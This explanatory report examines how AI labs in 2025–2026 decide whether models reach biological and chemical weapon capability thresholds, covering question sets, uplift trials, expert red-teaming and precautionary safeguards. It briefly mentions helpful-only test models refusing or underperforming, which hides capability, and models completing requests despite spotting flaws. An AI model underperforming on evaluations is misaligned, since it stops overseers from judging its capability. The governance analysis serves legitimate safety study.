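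This is a reasonable argument about industry-wide risk, but the old promise was valuable because it didn't depend on competitors, and a company can nearly always find a competitor that seems less careful. OpenAI and Google DeepMind allow themselves similar flexibility. OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, announce the change, judge that overall risk will not meaningfully increase, and stay more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind can treat weaker protections on a similarly capable public model as a reason to think its own release adds little risk.

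The rewrite changed the rules for known biological and chemical weapons less than readers might expect from the argument over pausing. Anthropic still says it will keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 on models that reach CB-1, regardless of what others do. For CB-2, Anthropic's own plan doesn't match what it recommends to companies. It recommends making models hard to jailbreak or steal, even for well-resourced attackers, but it plans to apply protections of at least ASL-3 strength to a wider range of uses.

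In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. On 30 November it paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which also proposed principles for AI legislation.

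The pause is evidence that Anthropic will sometimes hold back without a binding promise. But it doesn't restore the promise, because the company can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes. Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version of its policy as the latest on 2 December.

### What the law requires

Companies began publishing these policies voluntarily, but California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) now requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must review it at least once a year and, if they make a material change, publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

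The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. They can use the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that signs must write a safety and security framework, define the risk levels it will accept and keep the framework up to date. CIO Dive notes that developers must also provide technical documentation for EU officials to review. OpenAI describes its *Frontier Governance Framework* as a public summary of the framework it maintains under the code, so the public may see less than officials do.

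California and the EU leave each company to decide exactly how much biological help is too much. The company writes its own capability threshold, and the authorities can then check whether it follows its framework.

However, the legal documents set a lower threshold for harm. OpenAI's document covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. A poisoning that killed 60 people would meet that definition but fall far short of the thousands of victims in the Preparedness Framework. Yet OpenAI describes a model's abilities the same way for Tier 2 as for High, so the lower figure does not by itself mean that a weaker model needs extra restrictions.

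OpenAI (2026) says its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also addresses the legal requirements in a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. If Anthropic broke a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, it would therefore not automatically break California's law, unless it had made the same promise in the Frontier Compliance Framework.

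## How labs measure whether a new model has that capability

Labs can't settle the question directly by giving a new model to people who want to build a weapon and seeing whether they succeed, so they rely on substitutes. The more realistic substitutes cost more. A company can run multiple-choice questions on every version of a model, but a trial that compares people with and without the model needs many hours of work from paid volunteers. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that it may skip such trials for models that don't advance the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change its assessment.

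### Why labs test models without safeguards

Labs want to know what a model could do for someone who got past its guardrails or stole it, and refusals would hide that. For example, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* scored every refusal as zero in its tests of language models working alone on a long virology task.

Anthropic therefore does much of its biological testing on a helpful-only version, which differs slightly from the model it releases. For Mythos 5, Anthropic tested an earlier version and expected it to perform similarly to the final model, but did not directly compare the two. Even without safeguards, the test version sometimes refused or underperformed on a small share of the tasks. In September, Anthropic suspected that the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 had somewhat worse scientific weaknesses than the final model, and said this modestly reduced its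 confidence in the results. This kind of error is dangerous because it makes the model look less capable than it is.

### Question sets

The cheapest tests are sets of questions with known answers. The Virology Capabilities Test, from SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, consists of virology questions with images. The model has to pick out every true statement from a list, and software checks the answer. Experts took the same test with 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resources except language models or colleagues. They averaged 0.221, while Mythos 5 scored 0.56.

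Some question sets have little to do with real laboratory work. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* criticises ProtocolQA, a test in which models look for errors that its creators inserted into published laboratory instructions. Real mistakes may look quite different, and an attacker could read the correct published version. Epoch AI also thought many questions in another set, WMDP, resembled a science quiz.

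A question set can still provide reassurance, but only if it is clearly easier than helping a novice make a weapon and the model clearly fails it. Luca Righetti, later a senior author of the laboratory trial with 153 novices, made this argument in *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* (2024).

Righetti applied this to o1-preview, which OpenAI released in 2024. OpenAI had concluded that the model could not meaningfully help novices, because making a weapon "requires hands-on laboratory skills that the models cannot replace". The company was still developing a real laboratory test with Los Alamos National Laboratory, so it cited three multiple-choice tests as early indicators.

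None of them met both conditions. The final model scored 81% on ProtocolQA, while experts who could use Google had scored about 79%. A near-final version scored 69% on questions about practical know-how that scientists rarely publish, but OpenAI gave no expert score, so readers couldn't tell whether 69% was a failure. The model clearly trailed experts only on a set of problems about copying and combining DNA, where it scored 39%, experts scored 60%, and guessing would have scored 20%. But that test was designed to measure help for professional biologists, and the experts had specialised software that the model lacked, so a model could fail it and still be useful to a beginner.

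Righetti wrote that he couldn't tell whether o1-preview met OpenAI's definition of high risk, and that he didn't know if OpenAI could either. This seems right on the published evidence. He also credited OpenAI with releasing enough detail for outsiders to check its reasoning, when other companies published much less.

The researcher who created BioLP-bench, a similar test, replied that tests of supposedly the same skill could give very different results. GPT-4o and an older version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had similar scores on ProtocolQA, 53% and 48%, but scored 17% and 7% on BioLP-bench. Righetti had suggested that BioLP-bench was simply harder. That would explain why both models scored lower on it, but not why GPT-4o scored more than twice as high as Claude.

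### Longer tasks

In a longer task, a model works through a complex project, often with software tools. A grader compares the result with a rubric, a list of what a good answer should contain. Anthropic uses two long virology tasks to test whether a model can plan a complicated process from start to finish. It developed them with SecureBio and the consultancies Deloitte and Signature Science.

The table gives Anthropic's automated results for known biological weapons, with the level that the company considers notable for each test.

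| Test | Notable level | Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long virology task 1 | Above 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Long virology task 2 | Above 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Expert average of 0.221 | 0.56 | 0.58, on an updated version |
| Getting past DNA suppliers' safety checks | 10 of 10 cases | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

These scores are less precise than they look. Mythos 5 scored below the older Mythos Preview's 0.81 on the first virology task, but Anthropic did not think the model had become less capable. It found that Mythos 5 wrote shorter answers and left out small steps that the rubric rewarded. When Anthropic updated the software for the Virology Capabilities Test, Mythos 5's score rose from 0.56 to 0.59 and Opus 5's fell from 0.59 to 0.55. This reversed their order, so a gap of a few hundredths between two models means very little.

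Anthropic plans to drop the test about DNA suppliers. Its automatic grading can reject designs that might work and pass designs that would not, so the scores are not good evidence of whether a model's designs would work in a laboratory.

Human graders are better at judging whether a plan makes sense, and Anthropic used them for a 16-hour exercise with Mythos 5. It paired each of six biologists with an expert in using language models and asked the teams to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. The task is harmless but requires the skills that the company worries about. Three of the biologists were plant disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. Two of the generalist teams outscored all three specialist teams, which suggested that the model had made up for the generalists' missing expertise. Anthropic called this its strongest single piece of evidence that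 Mythos 5 might meet CB-2.

The company repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 and five biologists. This time the specialist teams scored slightly higher, although the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. With only two or three teams of each kind, one unusually good biologist could have changed the result of either exercise. Every team had the model, so the exercise could not measure how much the model helped. The graders of the June exercise estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, but nobody tested this estimate by trying to write a plan without it.

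### Expert red-teaming

Red-teamers can follow up on an answer, change direction and look for dangers that a fixed test does not cover. Anthropic's panels include specialists in virology, biosecurity and chemical and biological defence, who use the model to develop attack scenarios. They rate uplift on the company's 0-to-4 scale and feasibility from 0 to 3, where 3 means a motivated expert could carry out the plan without significant changes.

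These sessions produced the most informative findings about Mythos 5. Reviewers found it very good at mastering the scientific literature and combining knowledge from different fields. It also made arithmetic mistakes, gave overoptimistic plans until someone challenged it, and rarely came up with anything new. It often identified a flaw in a request but carried out the request anyway. No multiple-choice test would have revealed this habit, which matters a great deal in a long project because one error can ruin all the later steps.

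The numerical ratings are less reliable. Of the three chemistry experts who rated Mythos 5.1, two found it comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it 0. The biology experts' median rating was 2, meaning the model saved them meaningful time. The experts also rated the feasibility of scenarios they had helped create, and people tend to rate their own plans too favorably.

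Experts may also get better results than a novice would, because they know what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer. Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge Mythos 5.1 caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. In September, the company had its own STEM fellows try red-teaming for the first time. They still needed their subject knowledge to get useful answers, and their plans scored low on feasibility.

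### Trials of people with and without the model

Red-teamers can say that a model helped them, but they can't know how they would have done without it. An uplift trial provides that comparison by giving one group the model and the internet, giving another only the internet, and setting both the same tasks. If the researchers assign people at random and the groups are large enough, the model is the most likely explanation for a difference in their results.

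There are two common ways to express the result:

difference = average score with the model − average score without it

ratio = average score with the model ÷ average score without it

The same improvement can look large or small depending on whether it is reported as a difference or a ratio. In the computer-based novice trial, average accuracy rose from about 5% to 17%, a difference of 12 percentage points and a ratio of about 3.4. In the laboratory trial, 68.8% of people with models succeeded at growing and maintaining cells, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference of 13.5 points but a ratio of only about 1.25. A given difference produces a larger ratio when the control group's score is low, so a reader needs both groups' scores.

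The novice trial's headline figure, 4.16, is higher than 3.4, apparently because it is an odds ratio. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and an odds ratio above 1 is always larger than the plain ratio of the same two scores.

Small groups make either measure unreliable. Suppose three of eight people succeed with a model and one of eight succeeds without it. The difference is 25 percentage points and the ratio is 3. If one more person had succeeded without the model, the ratio would have been 1.5. If nobody had succeeded without it, the ratio would have been undefined.

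Chance could easily produce the original result. If the same four people would have succeeded with or without the model, random assignment would put at least three of them in the model group about 28% of the time. With 80 people in each group and the same success rates, chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand trials.

#### Trials of written plans

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an early trial of GPT-4 with 100 people. Fifty were biologists with PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and fifty were student-level participants who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Everyone did five written research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Each task involved a different agent so that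 nobody would learn a complete process. The specialists who graded the answers did not know which participants had used GPT-4.

On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy by 0.88 and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for multiple comparisons. The two gains are also hard to compare because the experts used a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse, while the students used the ordinary one. About 10% of the students' conversations included a refusal or technical error, so some of the gap may reflect the safeguards rather than the students' lack of expertise.

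GPT-4 is long out of date, but a statistical problem OpenAI raised when testing it remains. Researchers usually require strong evidence before they announce an effect, to avoid false alarms, but missing a dangerous effect may be much worse. A result that isn't statistically significant should not reassure anyone if the trial was too small to detect the effect.

Anthropic ran a planning trial for Claude Opus 4, the first model it released under ASL-3. Anthropic said it wanted to compare a model's usefulness with that of the easiest alternative, the internet. Participants had up to two days to write a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other group also had Claude without safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) reports that the groups had 8 to 10 people, recruited through two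 contractors, and that Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric.

*LLM Novice Uplift* calls the gain in Anthropic's trials notable but criticises their extremely small samples. Perrigo reported in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that Opus 4 had advised novices better than earlier models in internal testing. The graders scored only written plans, so the trial could not show whether anyone could carry one out.

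Most companies had no human uplift trial, not even a small one. The Future of Life Institute listed none for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu AI. It presumably did not count OpenAI's GPT-4 study, which was then about a year and a half old.

The trials for Mythos 5 were also small. Seven chemists with PhDs worked with the model and three worked with only the internet. Anthropic reported significant uplift, but three people are far too few to establish how well chemists do without a model. In a biological exercise, five three-person teams developed catastrophic scenarios with the model's help, and external experts found critical gaps in every scenario.

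#### What people add to a model, and what they lose

A model's own test score does not determine how much the model will help someone. In the computer-based trial, novices using models often scored lower than the models alone. On LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions, the best model scored 0.605 by itself, while novices who used models averaged 0.422. The novices sometimes failed to get the best answer from the model, or didn't trust it when they should have.

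A model can also help people more than its own score suggests. Righetti points to an OpenAI test in which novices' scores rose from 20–30% to 50–70% with GPT-4o, although OpenAI later reported that the model by itself scored about zero on that test. OpenAI may have changed the questions or the scoring in between, so this isn't firm evidence. But a person could plausibly break a problem into pieces that a model can handle.

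The design of a task can also hide uplift. In the computer-based trial, people without models scored slightly higher on a long virology problem than people with them, 0.582 against 0.534. The researchers had given every participant the most important scientific paper, so models couldn't help by finding it. Comparisons with experts also need care. Novices with models beat the expert average on three of four tests, but the experts had at most half an hour per question and couldn't use models.

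#### The laboratory trial

The trial by Hong and colleagues tested whether any of this carries over to physical work. When planning it, they assumed that about 19% of people without models would complete the core tasks, compared with 40% of those with them. Subject experts and skilled forecasters separately predicted 12% and 27%. Only 6.6% of people without models and 5.2% of those with them succeeded. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if models doubled the odds of success.

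The evidence of help was clearer for the cell task, where people with models succeeded about six days sooner. Among participants who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of those with models succeeded, compared with 62.5% of those without. However, this was one of many comparisons, so it is weaker evidence than if it had been the trial's main result.

After several weeks, participants with models rated them as less helpful than they had at first, while those without models increasingly believed that a model would have helped. Participants who used models more heavily did no better at the cell task. The researchers suggest that novices may not know enough to spot a wrong answer or ask a good follow-up question.

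The trial may overstate the danger because participants did not have to set up a laboratory, obtain materials or combine all the steps into one project, as a real attacker would. It may also understate the danger, since participants had only four hours of training in using models and a more practised person might have got more help from them.

### What counts as a jump

A clear gain over the previous model is the easiest change to interpret because labs can give both models the same test. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) cites Claude Opus 4's "clearly superior performance" over Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some tests. Some outside red-teamers also found Opus 4 qualitatively different from any model they had tested. Claude Sonnet 4, from the same generation, improved more modestly. Agreement between test results and red-teamers' judgments is better evidence of a real jump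 in capability than a higher score on one test.

Passing an expert baseline can also count as a jump, but only the first time a model does it. Mythos 5 scored more than twice the expert average on the Virology Capabilities Test, but Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 had already beaten that average with scores of 0.50 and 0.47, so by June 2026 Anthropic learned almost nothing from another model passing it.

A test is saturated when models score so high that it no longer separates one model from another, or safe models from dangerous ones. The Virology Capabilities Test is saturated in the second sense. Models can still score higher on it, but every strong model now passes the level that once seemed notable, so a company can no longer use it to rule out danger. This is how Anthropic's models came to be in the company's "zone of ambiguity".

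When Anthropic's models failed easy tests, the company could treat them as safe without much further evidence. By June, its models had saturated those tests, so it needed a reason not to add protections. It said it would treat Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities "by default without compelling evidence to the contrary".

### Harder tests with unpublished data

For CB-2, Anthropic needed problems that would challenge even its strongest models. It worked with Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company that had unpublished experimental data. A model can't have memorised answers that were never public, so a good score has to come from reasoning or skilled use of data.

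One test uses a harmless virus that carries genes into patients' cells. Dyno supplied 1,000 altered versions of the virus's outer shell, and the model had to estimate how likely each was to assemble correctly. It had up to 24 hours, a powerful processor and no internet access, and could submit its predictions only once. Anthropic ran every model eight times in each of five conditions. In some conditions the model had to rely on its own knowledge, while in others it also had a specialised protein model or public data to build one.

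The score is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen working shell above a randomly chosen faulty one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Anthropic considers it notable if a model using only its own knowledge beats a simple application of ESM-2, an existing protein model.

Every Claude model that Anthropic tested from Sonnet 4.6 onward passed that level, so passing no longer set Mythos 5 apart. Anthropic also ran the test with public data about a different type of the same virus, which could mislead a careless user. Earlier models did worse with the data than without it, while Mythos 5 did about as well either way. Anthropic took this as a sign of better scientific judgement and as some of its strongest evidence for CB-2 capability. The inference is reasonable, but no people have taken the test, so it isn't known whether the data would have misled an expert.

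Mythos 5.1 did not extend the gain consistently. It scored highest in two conditions but slightly below Opus 5 in two others.

Dyno's second test does have a human baseline, drawn from 57 people at the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology. A model receives experimental scores for a set of RNA sequences, without being told what they measure. It must predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that would score well. Mythos 5 beat at least 90% of the people on prediction, and one of its eight attempts produced a better design than any of theirs.

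Anthropic describes both tests as necessary but not sufficient evidence. They cover prediction and early design, and a real weapons programme would involve many other steps. Before launch, Anthropic also could not make and test the biological designs that Mythos 5 produced in its wider evaluations, so it didn't know whether they would work.

### Outside criticism of the CB-2 finding

Outside reviewers who examined the published evidence on Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 agreed with Anthropic that the model probably fell short of CB-2, but were less satisfied with how the company had reached that conclusion. Most of the case rested on red-teamers' reports that the model had poor strategic judgement and few original ideas, and the reviewers thought fewer than ten experts might have taken part. They wanted larger panels and new automated tests that could keep up with the next model.

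The reviewers also suspected that the RNA test understated what Mythos 5.1 could do. People had two to three hours, while the model had a two-hour limit and an allowance of text worth about $50. The reviewers estimated that the people had two to ten times the model's resources. Anthropic's own results give this some support. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure when Anthropic gave it 24 hours, double the allowance and reports from earlier attempts, though the reports may have helped more than the extra time.

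The reviewers' most serious complaint was that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of the model's chemical and biological risk, although it had given outside groups access to assess other kinds of risk. Outside organisations helped build, run and grade several of the tests, and an earlier Anthropic system card lists biological red-teaming with CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI. But the reviewers wanted an outside assessor to go further by examining all the results, deciding whether they supported the company's conclusion, and publishing its findings.

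Anthropic had already conceded part of this criticism in its system card. It said that automated tests were not enough to decide the matter for Mythos-class models, and that weaknesses in the helpful-only version had made the company less confident. The case for an independent assessor is strong because outsiders can't use a table of scores to check a decision that depends on how a few experts interpret a long series of conversations.

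## How the decision is made before release

The people who test a model write up their findings, and a few senior people at the company then decide whether to restrict it.

OpenAI puts the findings into two reports. The capabilities report gives the evidence on whether the model has reached a threshold, and the safeguards report describes the protections and how well they work. Both go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior staff, which can recommend going ahead, testing further or strengthening the protections. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a committee of its board oversees it.

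OpenAI needs both reports because it can release a model rated High if it judges the safeguards good enough. It could therefore make a dangerous mistake by underrating the model or by overrating the safeguards.

At Anthropic, specialists write up their findings, and colleagues comment on the analysis. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the company's policy, then makes the final decision. Under the 2025 version of the policy, the chief executive shared that responsibility. The company considers the model it plans to release, several versions saved during training, and results from outside testers.

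If Anthropic already has the necessary protections, it may analyse in less detail whether a model has crossed a threshold, because the answer has less effect on the overall risk. This saves work, but outsiders may never get a clear answer.

Neither company's procedure requires approval from anyone outside it.

### Claude Opus 4: protection before proof

Anthropic began preparing for its first ASL-3 decision one model ahead, with Claude Sonnet 3.7. It judged that model far enough below the threshold to release under ASL-2, its baseline protections, but the model had improved on some tasks related to biological weapons. Anthropic therefore decided to give its next top model ASL-3 protections even if it couldn't yet show that the model needed them. It wanted to have the protections ready before they were essential and to start fixing their flaws.

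Anthropic launched that model, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025. It did better than Sonnet 3.7 in testing, but Anthropic still couldn't say whether it had crossed the threshold. The company pointed out that this takes longer to establish as models get closer to a threshold. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist and then also its Responsible Scaling Officer, told Perrigo that the company wasn't certain the model was dangerous, but that it seemed too near the threshold to treat as safe.

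Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3 and kept testing it. The company said it might remove the extra protections if further tests showed that the model was below the ASL-3 threshold. It also had to check whether the model needed ASL-4, the next level up, and concluded that it did not. Claude Sonnet 4, released at the same time, stayed under ASL-2 because its smaller gains had not brought it near the ASL-3 threshold.

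Anthropic's policy required stronger protections for a model that had reached a capability threshold, and also for one that the company had not yet shown to be sufficiently far below it. Since Anthropic couldn't rule out that Opus 4 had the capability, the policy arguably required it to apply ASL-3, although Anthropic described the decision as a precaution that the policy allowed.

### ChatGPT agent and GPT-5

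OpenAI faced the same uncertainty two months later with ChatGPT agent, which combined two earlier products, one that operated a web browser and one that carried out long research tasks. Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid* that it was the first product OpenAI had rated High for biological risk. OpenAI activated the safeguards for that rating without definitive evidence that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause biological harm.

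Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, publicly defended the decision. He wasn't certain that the model would enable a novice to cause severe harm, but thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release it without strong protections. He also thought models now did more than repeat what people can find with a search engine, though that may not have been true in 2024.

Barak also said he worried more about biology than about nuclear weapons because materials are less of an obstacle in biology, so protection depends more on the scarcity of knowledge and laboratory skill. He thought ChatGPT agent without safeguards could narrow the knowledge gap by giving advice closer to an expert's. This is a good reason for caution, though the laboratory trial with 153 novices suggests that skill is harder to supply than knowledge.

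NTI, a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, praised the decision. In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, Teran called this kind of precaution essential for emerging technologies and recommended it to other developers. Teran also approved of OpenAI's detailed system card and its use of outside red-teamers, but left open how well the safeguards would resist jailbreaks, how OpenAI would vet researchers who needed fuller access, and how quickly it would catch malicious users. These questions matter at least as much as the High rating, which reduces risk only if the safeguards it triggers work.

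In August 2025, OpenAI made the same decision about GPT-5 Thinking, again without definitive evidence. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes GPT-5 as a system in which a router sends each question either to a fast model or to a slower one that reasons before it answers. OpenAI gave the reasoning model the High rating, but did not give that rating to any of its fast "Instant" models until May 2026.

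### Why a lab would act without proof

Precautionary activation means applying protections because a lab can't rule out that a model has a dangerous capability, even though it hasn't shown that the model has one. The case for it depends on how much the harm from the two possible mistakes differs. A lab that protects a harmless model spends more on computing and blocks some legitimate questions, but it can lift the restrictions later, whereas someone might use an unprotected dangerous model to start a pandemic. Kaplan observed that most other things a terrorist could do might kill 10 or 100 people, while COVID killed millions.

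In simplified form, protections are worth adding when:

chance the model is dangerous × expected harm if it is unprotected × share of that harm the protections prevent > cost of the protections

A lab might reasonably add protections on evidence that falls far short of proof that a model is dangerous. As an invented example, suppose the expected harm from a dangerous model without protections is 1,000 times the cost of the protections, and the protections would prevent half of that harm. They are then worth adding if the chance that the model is dangerous is greater than 1 in 500.

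By the same calculation, the argument for restrictions is weaker when they block many legitimate requests or are easy to bypass. Anthropic expected the Opus 4 protections to need moderate extra computing and to wrongly block requests in only a narrow range of traffic. Kaplan said the company was trying to block only the most destructive misuses. Blocking most of biology would hinder students, doctors and scientists much more, so it would be justified only if the danger were more likely. Protections that a determined attacker can easily bypass prevent little harm, however likely the danger is.

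Precautionary activation also lets a lab earn revenue from a model during further testing, which could take months. By adding protections straight away, Anthropic could launch Opus 4 before it had finished assessing the model. This was more cautious than releasing it under ASL-2, but less cautious than delaying the release until the assessment was finished.

The argument works only if labs are also willing to reverse a precaution when the evidence improves, as OpenAI reportedly did when it later lowered GPT-5's rating. Otherwise, restrictions would accumulate on models that don't need them. But a lab under commercial pressure may find it easier to convince itself that a restriction is unnecessary than to add one, so a decision to relax protections deserves at least as much scrutiny as a decision to add them.

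### GPT-5.5 Instant and mixed evidence

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) announced the first High rating for one of the company's fast models. The biological evidence was mixed. The model beat the typical expert on virology questions but did worse than experts on two tests about correcting faulty laboratory procedures. On a fourth test, it exceeded the expert level only if OpenAI counted refusals and deliberately limited answers as correct.

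OpenAI didn't say which of these results was decisive. It explained more clearly why it rated the same model High in cybersecurity. When OpenAI let GPT-5.5 Instant reason for much longer than it can for ordinary users, the model closely matched GPT-5.4 Thinking, which already had that rating. OpenAI may have reasoned similarly in biology, since it warned that its tests show only the minimum a model can do. Better prompts or additional training methods might get more out of it.

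OpenAI also had to judge the safeguards. On one set of artificial test conversations, the model's training had become less effective at preventing unsafe answers about biology. OpenAI then tested the model together with the automated monitors that would run alongside it, and the combination did significantly better. Testing them together is a fair way to decide on a release, because people use the whole system, but it means OpenAI was relying more on the monitors than it would have with a better-trained model.

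### Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5

In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software. Anthropic said it wanted stronger safeguards before it offered a model that capable to everyone. By June it thought the safeguards were ready, and it released one new model in two forms, Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5 for vetted partners.

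Anthropic assumed that a model as strong as Mythos 5 met CB-1, the threshold for help with known weapons, as it had assumed for earlier models. The decision on CB-2, the threshold for help with new weapons, was harder. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was close to this threshold but had not crossed it, and described this as "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models".

A model reaches CB-2 if it can replace a world-leading specialist. Anthropic thought this might now be possible in a few areas, but judged Mythos 5 too weak at coming up with ideas and recovering from serious errors to do it more widely. The company also gave less weight to some impressive test results because AI systems tend to do worse in real work than on well-defined tests, and because getting the best science out of a model still takes expertise in both the science and the model.

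These reasons are plausible but not very reassuring. Anthropic acknowledged that it knew the gap between tests and real work best from software engineering and could only expect the same in biology. The need for expertise also does little to stop the people CB-2 covers, since a team with millions of dollars and several recent PhDs is more likely than almost any other user to have that expertise.

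Anthropic also concluded that Mythos 5 could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on a new biological weapon and materially increase their chances of success. That finding might well have met the earlier definition of CB-2, which Anthropic replaced on 26 May, two weeks before the launch. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, criticises the new definition for considering only whether a model can substitute for scarce human expertise, and not how else it might help.

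Regardless of the finding on CB-2, Anthropic acted on its concern about new weapons by releasing Fable 5 with the ASL-3 filters and additional classifiers that covered most of biology and chemistry. It also planned to let vetted researchers use the model without the biological restrictions.

The added protections did much less to prevent theft. Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 security and acknowledged that a sophisticated state could have a significant chance of accessing the model's biological abilities without the protections if it made a determined attempt, for example by stealing the weights. The company had no evidence that such states were prioritizing this. It rated the risk of a catastrophe from new chemical or biological weapons as low, with significant uncertainty, but higher than for any of its previous models.

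### The latest releases

Anthropic has made similar decisions about later models. In September 2026 it judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 met CB-1 but not CB-2, and it kept the same biological safeguards on Fable 5.1.

Later that month, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5.5 and gave it Fable's expanded biological safeguards too. Until then, Opus models had been the less capable ones that answered the biology requests Fable could not. But Opus 5.5 matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on many general tests and differed from it only modestly on chemical and biological ones. The decision suggests that Anthropic bases the restrictions on a model's ability rather than its place in the product range.

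Anthropic decided in November that Mythos 5.2 also fell short of CB-2. Mowshowitz quotes some of the evidence from its system card. In one exercise, 13 of 16 people working on a problem about viruses that infect bacteria said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. But no plan from these exercises had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz thought it unlikely that such a modest improvement had taken the model over the threshold. He worried more that a series of modest improvements would eventually add up to a dangerous one, and he was not convinced that Anthropic's method would catch it in advance. Anthropic again offered Fable to everyone with safeguards and let organisations doing beneficial biomedical work apply for Mythos.

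OpenAI first announced that it could not rule out Critical capability, its highest threshold, in cybersecurity. It then released GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI (2026) describes as its first model to reach that threshold. According to OpenAI's account of the assessment, a model can qualify as Critical by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. By releasing Astra, the company was in effect asserting that it had the safeguards its framework requires for a Critical model. It also reported that Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones. The case matters for biology because it shows that OpenAI can release a model even after rating it Critical.

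Google publishes its own assessments of major models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers CBRN weapons, cybersecurity, AI research and harmful manipulation. The company concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached its critical level for CBRN weapons.

### The lab as its own judge

All these decisions share a weakness that Perrigo pointed out when Anthropic launched Opus 4: the company judged its own compliance with its policy, and breaking the policy carried no external penalty beyond possible damage to its reputation. California has since made some promises enforceable, but the company still decides whether a model has crossed a threshold.

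Anthropic makes that decision under commercial pressure. Claude was already bringing in more than $2 billion a year when Opus 4 came out, and it competed directly with ChatGPT. Anthropic argued that under its policy this pressure encourages safety work, because a company that can't release a model without protections has a financial reason to build them in time. That is true, but the company has the same financial reason to conclude that its protections are good enough, or that a model falls just short of the next threshold.

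The precautionary decisions are only limited evidence that a lab will resist this pressure, because the lab could usually still release the model. Anthropic gave up more when it kept Mythos Preview from most customers for about two months and when it paused general releases of new advanced models in November.

A decision to apply protections also doesn't guarantee that the company applies them everywhere. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic introduced its blocking classifiers in May 2025 but did not run them on contractors' conversations until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed this in its *Risk Report*, published in August 2026. It deserves credit for the disclosure, but an outside auditor might have found the gap much sooner.

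Anthropic said it rewrote its policy in February partly to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The system card for Mythos 5 lists the strongest evidence for and against CB-2, which makes the decision easier for readers to question, though they can't overrule it.

### What a threshold does if the lab acts early

*Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes several leading labs, describes thresholds as predefined notions of risk that indicate when additional action is warranted. If a lab adds protections before a model crosses a threshold, it isn't clear what crossing it would change.

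gentic.news makes this objection to both of Anthropic's main decisions. The company applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 without knowing whether the model had reached the threshold. A year later it reached opposite conclusions about CB-1 and CB-2 for Mythos 5, yet added protections in response to both. Crossing CB-2 would have made surprisingly little practical difference, because Anthropic had already extended its protections to more uses, which is the main thing its policy requires at that level.

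Thresholds still have some value when labs act early. They require a company to ask whether each major model meets them, design tests to find out, and publish some kind of answer. They also give outsiders a definition to hold the company to. Without the CB-2 threshold, critics would have had much less to base their arguments on in June.

Unclear evidence is a more serious problem. Anthropic assumes by default that a strong model has CB-1 capabilities, but it did not assume the same for CB-2. According to the article on gentic.news, gaps in measurement bias the decision towards finding that a model has not crossed the threshold. This is convincing for new weapons, because a lab can't build one to test a model's design, so it may never have decisive evidence that the model is dangerous.

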